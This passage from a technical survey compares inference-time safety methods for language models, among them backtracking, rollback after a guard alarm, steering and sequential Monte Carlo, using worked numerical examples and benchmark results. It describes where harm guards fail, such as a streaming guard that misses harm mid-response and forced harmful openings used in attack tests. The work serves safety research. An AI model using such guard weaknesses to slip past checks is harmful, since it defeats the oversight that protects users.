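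In the last test, the model had to write a sentence without the letter e. The scorer only checked whether the text so far contained an e, and multiplied the result by a factor α for each token still to come. If tokens containing an e make up a share q of the next-token probability, VGB goes back with probability α / (α + 1 − q). With α = 0.5, this is 33% when q is zero and 83% when q is 0.9. Even such a simple check can therefore make VGB leave a prefix from which nearly every continuation fails. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those written by forbidding the letter at each step.

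*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to text diffusion models, where going back means masking a token again. It includes a baseline without re-masking, to separate the effect of going back from that of the scorer.

### CARE: going back after harm appears

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies rollback to harmful text, but with a much simpler rule than VGB's. The program holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the whole response so far. If the guard finds harm, the program deletes the buffered tokens and writes a replacement, with up to five attempts.

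The guard reacts to harm already in the text and doesn't forecast it. If it detects the harm at the first check after the onset, the deletion also removes the 20 to 40 tokens before the onset. If the harm became nearly certain several paragraphs earlier, the deletion wouldn't go back far enough to remove the text that led to it.

In the tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered prompts from BeaverTails. Without intervention, 12.28% of its responses were harmful. The table compares ways of writing the replacement. Quality is a win rate against GPT-4o, and the wait includes the initial 40 tokens.

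| Replacement method | Harmful | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
| ARGS with the guard as reward model | 6.59% | 56.2 | 61 |
| Fixed apology, then ordinary sampling | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Self-criticism written by the model | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

Contrastive decoding lowers the probability of tokens favoured by an uncensored version of the model. When the program used it on every token, 6.55% of responses were harmful and quality fell almost to zero. Using it only after an alarm avoids most of that loss of quality.

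Ordinary sampling after rollback removed less than a fifth of the harmful responses. The average wait of 66 tokens corresponds to 0.65 retries per response. If only the 12% of responses that would have been harmful caused retries, each used about five. This suggests that the base model kept writing harmful text from the same prefix, so going back 40 tokens was often not far enough. An apology or self-criticism works better because it changes the text that the model continues from.

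Going further back also appears to help more than retrying more often. With a 20-token buffer, the harmful rate levelled off at about 4.5%, even with up to 28 retries. With a single retry, enlarging the buffer to 60 tokens lowered the rate to about 1%. However, a larger buffer leaves more room for self-criticism. The published wait at the 60-token setting, about 120 tokens, would mean an average of one retry per response. That is surprisingly high, since only 12% of responses were harmful to begin with.

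The same classifier served as the guard and the final evaluator, so the results don't count harm that it missed. CARE continues writing after its last failed attempt to remove harm, so the results still include harm that the classifier found. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing to answer at that point, which would lower the measured rate of harm without improving the classifier.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses an earlier trigger. It checks a response claim by claim and goes back unless the guard's scores for acceptable categories exceed those for unacceptable ones by a chosen margin, so a borderline claim can cause a rollback before the guard's scores clearly indicate harm.

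### Text the user has already seen

CARE's buffer lets the program delete text without the user noticing, but delays the first word. The replacement text can still look odd. In one published example, about finding out where a girl lives, the reply breaks off to apologise three times.

VGB can go back as far as the prompt, so no token is final until the walk stops. To avoid visible corrections, an operator has to hold back the whole reply until then. The operator could instead treat displayed text as fixed and let the walk go back only within the hidden text, but then VGB couldn't undo a choice in the displayed text that made the harm likely.

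The operator could also let the program withdraw text from the screen. This works for a harmless paragraph that was likely to lead to harmful text, but it can't make a user forget harmful instructions. It also creates a problem when harm builds up from separate facts. Suppose the user has read the names of the woman's employer and gym before the program deletes both and starts again. The judge might rate a new reply that gives only her training evenings and her walk home as less dangerous than the original, but the user now has all four facts. The judge would have to assess everything the user has seen, including deleted text. VGB's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the score of a finished response doesn't depend on what the program deleted.

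Developers can also train a model to go back by itself, though this changes its weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes earlier methods in which the model returns to the beginning or writes a special reset token. Returning to the beginning removes the mistake however late it is noticed, but also discards the good parts of the response. Such training can also make ordinary answers worse. A model trained on one earlier kind of backtracking data won 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model, while a new kind, built from complete safe answers, raised this to 49.4%.

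## The methods compared on bias, variance and delayed harm

The dog example is small enough that we can work through every method by hand with the same numbers. The base model opens with sentence A 80% of the time and sentence B 20% of the time. Replies end safely 60% of the time after A and 95% of the time after B, but the misleading surface scores are 0.95 for A and 0.60 for B.

### Steering only the first sentence

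Suppose first that a program steers only the opening, the base model writes the rest, and no judge checks the result. FUDGE's rule multiplies the base probability by the score. With surface scores, this gives 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for A and 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 for B, so A's share is 0.76 / 0.88 = 86.4%. The chance of a safe reply is 0.864 × 0.60 + 0.136 × 0.95 = 64.8%, down from 67.0% without steering. The table shows the same calculation for the other rules.

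| Rule for the first sentence | A's share, surface scores | Safe, surface scores | A's share, exact values | Safe, exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 67.0% | 80% | 67.0% |
| Highest score | 100% | 60% | 0% | 95% |
| ARGS, w = 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| FUDGE's rule | 86.4% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% |
| Controlled Decoding, λ = 10 | 99.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 91.2% |
| Filter, c = 0.7 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 95% |
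| CARDS, threshold 0.7, β = 0.1 | 91.6% | 62.9% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Best of 4 first sentences | 99.8% | 60.1% | 41.0% | 80.7% |

Every rule does worse than no steering when it uses surface scores, and the rules that follow the score most closely do worst. Most of those rules do best when they use exact values instead. So a developer who doesn't know whether a score predicts harm can't make steering safer just by making it stronger.

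ARGS picks A even with exact values. B's higher value adds 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.53 to its score relative to A's, but A is four times as likely under the base model, which adds log 4 = 1.39 to A's score relative to B's. ARGS would pick B only if w were above about 4. InferenceGuard's critic passes any opening with more than a 50% chance of a safe ending, so both sentences pass with either set of scores. The choice then depends on which sentence the critic predicts will be more helpful.

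The 69.9% for FUDGE's rule is lower than 95% because the program steered only one sentence. If it kept steering with exact values, every reply would end safely and 71.6% would still open with A, as in the target distribution. Always choosing B is safer after one step, but it excludes all the safe replies that open with A.

### What the final judge repairs

Now suppose a judge labels each finished reply correctly. The simplest method draws four complete replies from the base model and returns one of the safe ones at random. All four are harmful 0.33⁴ = 1.2% of the time. When at least one is safe, the returned reply opens with A 71.6% of the time, the same share as in the target, because every safe base-model reply is a draw from the target.

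Redrawing only the rest of the reply is less effective. If the program keeps the first sentence and tries up to four endings, it fails 2.0% of the time, because a reply that opens with A has the same 40% risk on every attempt. A opens 79.6% of the successful replies, almost the same share as in the base model.

SMC can correct the opening as well, because it computes the final weights by dividing by the same scores that set how many copies each opening received. With surface scores as the twist and many particles, the average weight after the first sentence is 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. Safe replies have a final weight of 1.05 if they open with A and 1.67 if they open with B, so the average final weight is 0.864 × 0.60 × 1.05 + 0.136 × 0.95 × 1.67 = 0.545 + 0.216 = 0.761. The product of the two averages, 0.88 × 0.761 = 0.67, is the correct value of Z. A's share of the final weight is 0.545 / 0.761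 = 71.6%, as in the target.

With only four particles, a bad twist makes failure more likely. Each particle ends in harm 35.2% of the time, so if the particles were independent, all four would fail 1.5% of the time. Exact values would reduce this to 0.8%. In a real run, resampling can copy one opening several times, so the particles are not independent and the failure rate rises to 1.7%. A program that resamples only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles wouldn't resample here, because the effective sample size never drops below 3.8 out of 4. The method then reduces to drawing four complete replies and fails 1.2% of the time.

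The repair needs many particles when the twist nearly excludes a good opening, as it did with the warnings in the hostile-prompt example. If B's score were 0.05 instead of 0.60, 81% of runs with 16 independent particles would contain no B after resampling. SMC removes a bias that would otherwise persist, but it introduces variance that the program can reduce only by adding particles.

Zhu and Lu analyse a correction that works with one response at a time. The program writes a complete response under step-by-step guidance, then writes another and compares their weights to decide which to keep. In the dog example, a safe B always replaces a safe A, but a safe A replaces a safe B only 1.05 / 1.67 = 63% of the time. After many rounds, A's share settles at 71.6%. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, whereas the number of particles that is enough for SMC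 grows in proportion to it. However, the proof uses a number of candidates per step that grows as the square of the response length, and the rounds must run one after another.

VGB also reaches 71.6% in a long run. If it stops at the first safe reply, it needs an average of 2.4 trips down from the prompt.

### The comparison

In the table, "target" means the base model's distribution reweighted by the judge, and the costs are relative to writing one response.

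| Method | What it samples from | Source of bias | Source of variance | Cost | Needs a final judge? | Can show text early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, greedy | One fixed response | Wrong scores, and no attempt to match the target | None between runs | k scorer calls per token | No | Yes |
| FUDGE's rule | The target, if values are exact | Score errors that add up | Random choice of tokens | Up to 200 candidates scored per token | No | Yes |
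| Controlled Decoding | The base model, tilted towards high values | Score errors, magnified by the exponential | Random choice of tokens | Every candidate token scored | No | Yes |
| Value filter | The base model without low-value tokens | Errors near the threshold | Missing a rare safe token | 1 to K draws per token | No | Yes |
| Blockwise best-of-K | The best-scoring of K blocks, repeatedly | Score errors in each choice | Few candidates | K times the writing | No | Yes, by block |
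| CARDS | Segments accepted according to reward | Treating a reward as a value | Number of redraws | About 6.5 times the writing in its tests | No | Yes, by segment |
| InferenceGuard | Helpful candidates that pass a critic | Critic errors and forbidden tokens | Few candidates | About 60 times the running time in its tests | Yes, a cost model | Only text that all candidates share |
| Complete redraws | The target, when one passes | Only the judge's errors | All N may fail | N responses | Yes | No |
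| Twisted SMC | The target, with many particles | Too few particles | Lost openings and uneven weights | K responses plus scoring | Yes | Only text that all particles share |
| VGB | The target, after a long run | Stopping early | Running time | About T² moves or more for T steps | Yes, for an exact result | No |
| CARE | The base model, with recent text replaced after an alarm | Guard errors and openings it keeps | Number of retries | Replacement text and checks | No, the guard checks throughout | Yes, after a buffer |

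The last two columns are closely related because once a user has read sentence A, the program can no longer return a reply that opens with B. Displaying text early therefore reduces safety, especially when the opening determines the ending.

### When the last token decides

The reply about voting stays harmless until it gives the closing time, so the program doesn't have to forecast harm and only has to choose the last token well. Suppose the right hour has a base probability of 0.1 and a score of exactly 1, and the wrong hour has a base probability of 0.9 and a score of exactly 0.

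Even a perfect scorer can fail to prevent this harm if the rule that uses it is too weak. FUDGE's rule always writes the right hour if it is among the candidates. The value filter fails only if all 40 draws miss the right hour, which happens 1.5% of the time. Controlled Decoding with λ = 2 writes the wrong hour 55% of the time, because its exponential rule reduces the probability of a harmful token without reducing it to zero. ARGS with w = 1.5 always writes the wrong hour, because the reward adds only 1.5 to the right hour's score, while its log-probability is log 9 = 2.2 lower than the wrong hour's.

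SMC works well even if all its particles descend from one opening, because each particle still draws its own last token. A short rollback is also enough. Redrawing the complete reply works too, but it regenerates all the text to change one word.

### When an early choice makes harm likely

Early commitment to harm is harder to handle. To illustrate this, we can lower the chance of a safe ending after A in the dog example from 60% to 1% without changing the surface scores. Of the methods below, only the first three have no final judge.

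| Method, using surface scores where it needs a score | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19.8% |
| Highest score, or filter at 0.7 | 1% |
| FUDGE's rule | 13.8% |
| Choose A, then draw up to 16 endings | 14.9% |
| SMC, 16 particles treated as independent | 90.7% |
| Best of 16 complete replies | 97.1% |

Keeping or redrawing different openings matters far more here than trying many endings. VGB would also find a safe reply eventually, after about 11 trips on average. But if the program has only surface scores, complete redraws are better, because SMC uses those scores to remove some good openings. With exact values, the filter at 0.7 gives a safe reply 95% of the time without a final judge. SMC with four particles would still fail about 39% of the time if the base model proposes the sentences. All four particles open with A in 41% of runs, and resampling can't add a B that no particle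 drew. With 16 particles, the failure rate falls to about 2%.

Forecasts matter more when safe openings are rare. Suppose B appears only 1% of the time and a reply has ten sentences. Sixteen complete replies would include at least one safe reply 27% of the time. For roughly the same amount of writing, a program with exact values could draw up to 160 first sentences and keep the first B. Its reply would end safely about 76% of the time. This comparison ignores the work of scoring the sentences and finishing the reply. A good forecast avoids most of the text that complete redraws spend on bad openings, but it helps only if the program draws a good opening.

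StreamGuard's forecasts may be weakest late in a response, where they matter most for predicting delayed harm. Kavumba and colleagues train it on rollouts, but to limit the work of labeling long responses, they label prefixes densely near the beginning and more sparsely after that. This is sensible for data in which most harm comes early.

### When the judge misses the harm

No method in the table corrects harm that the judge labels safe, and such misses are common on some tests. HaloGuard 2.0, the streaming guard from Lenin and colleagues, misses 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes adversarial conversations. For responses longer than its training length, it reads one window from the start and one from the end, which together cover about twice that length, so it could miss harm in the middle of a very long response.

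Suppose the judge misses 30% of harmful replies at random. In the original dog example, the base model writes safe replies 67% of the time and harmful replies 33% of the time, so harmful replies that pass make up 0.33 × 0.30 = 9.9% of all replies. Of the replies that pass, 9.9 / 76.9 = 12.9% are harmful. Complete redraws, SMC with many particles and VGB after a long run all approach 12.9%, because that is the share of harmful replies in their target distribution.

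On a hostile prompt, searching longer can make a harmful reply more likely. If the base model answers safely only 1% of the time, 97% of the replies that pass the judge are harmful. A program that draws one reply and refuses if it fails returns a harmful reply about 30% of the time. A program that draws up to 16 replies does so 96% of the time, because it nearly always finds a harmful reply that the judge wrongly passes. When the judge is this unreliable, refusing after a few failures is safer than continuing to search.

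### Existing comparisons

No published study seems to have tested greedy guidance, redrawing and SMC on the same harmful prompts and grouped the results by when the harm begins. Einbinder and colleagues come closest by comparing decision rules, but their main comparison doesn't include SMC or group results this way.

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison at equal computation. They began each response from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the opening of a harmful answer, then let the model write at most 32 more tokens. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts. Beam search keeps several high-scoring partial responses, and Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing one.

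| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best of N finished responses | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Best-of-N beat both standard search methods. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the compute that scoring takes, since a search calls the guard model many times for every response it finishes. Their own method is a beam search whose scorer rates all possible next tokens in one call, and it did better than best-of-N with the same compute.

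This is good evidence that comparisons should count the scorer's computation, but it reveals little about delayed harm, because the responses are too short and the forced opening pushes the model towards immediate harm. Qiu and colleagues also trained their scorer to reproduce a guard's ratings of partial text, not to predict how the text would end. In a smaller test, looking two steps ahead lowered the tree search's attack success rate only from 90.6% to 87.5%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, in which case the difference is a single prompt.

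### A direct test

A direct test first needs a fixed definition of onset, because published measurements differ widely. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of unsafe responses are harmful from the first token. For Kelp, Li and colleagues asked a language model to find the first harmful word in each response, and only 1.25% of their samples had one within the first ten tokens. Both the datasets and the definitions differ. If a sentence begins harmlessly and ends with a dangerous instruction, annotators who mark whole sentences place the onset at its first character, while annotators who mark words place it perhaps 15 tokens later.

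For the test, researchers should sample responses from the base model without steering, mark where harm begins in each, and group the prompts by where it usually begins. They shouldn't group steered responses this way, because steering changes where harm appears and prevents it in some responses. A method could then look worse on late harm because it had prevented the easier cases.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful rate from 30% to 20%, researchers need about 300 prompts per method in each group. Einbinder and colleagues found that about 16% of one base model's responses to HH-RLHF prompts were harmful. If 9% of those turned harmful after the first sentence, as in the set that Kavumba and colleagues used, researchers would need roughly 21,000 responses to find 300 cases. Prompts designed to produce late harm would reduce that number. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes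 SingStreamBench, the Ant Group team's benchmark of 2,428 items, some of which combine one harmful question with one to three harmless ones. If the harmful question comes last, a base model that answers in order will write harmless text first.

But those prompts mostly test late onset without early commitment, since the model can still refuse the last question. To separate late onset from early commitment, researchers could cut harmful responses at fixed distances before the onset, such as 10, 50 and 200 tokens, and sample 64 rollouts from each cut. This would estimate the value to within about six percentage points (one standard error). They would then group the prefixes by distance and value, and check the groups with fresh rollouts so that chance variation in the counts doesn't distort them. Every method would start from the same prefixes. SMC would also run from the prompt, where it can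 still keep other openings, and VGB and rollback would be allowed to delete the prefix.

Each steering rule should run with three scorers: one trained on onset labels, one trained on the base model's own rollouts, and one that reads only the prompt. A useful fourth would predict the final label from the model's state after one token, as *ForeSight* does. If the rollout scorer helps no more than the prompt-only scorer on late harm, its apparent forecasts add nothing to steering. Every method should also run with and without the final judge. Otherwise SMC could beat a greedy method simply because it checks its finished responses, and only a comparison with best-of-N would reveal this.

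All methods should get the same budget of floating-point operations, including those for scorers, rollouts, rejected text and judge calls. Researchers should measure running time separately, because SMC can extend its particles in parallel while VGB must move step by step. They should also choose thresholds and steering strengths on separate prompts, and test several budgets, since a method that does poorly with four responses may do well with 64.

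The main measure is the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, with refusals and failed searches counted separately. A judge that took no part in steering should do the grading. When the Ant Group team tested detectors on freely written responses, they graded each detector against the majority vote of three others, which at least kept any detector from grading itself. People should also check a sample of the grades, because benchmark labels are often wrong or disputed. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard and found that 19.4% involved a mislabelled benchmark item and 18.1% a disagreement over policy.

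Repeating each method about 20 times per prompt would separate bias from variance. Where safe responses are common, researchers can sample the target exactly by keeping the base-model responses that pass the judge. They can then compare the openings of these responses with those of the steered ones. A consistent difference is bias, and the spread between runs is variance. Researchers should also measure how helpful the responses are and how often a method changes a response that would have been safe.

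For methods that show text early, the test should count the harmful words a user would have read before the program stopped or replaced the text. Kavumba and colleagues classify an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first harmful sentence, and otherwise as late or missed. On their 813 responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard was on time for 92.6%, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. These categories don't measure how many harmful words a user would have read, since an on-time alarm can come after nearly all of a harmful sentence has been shown.
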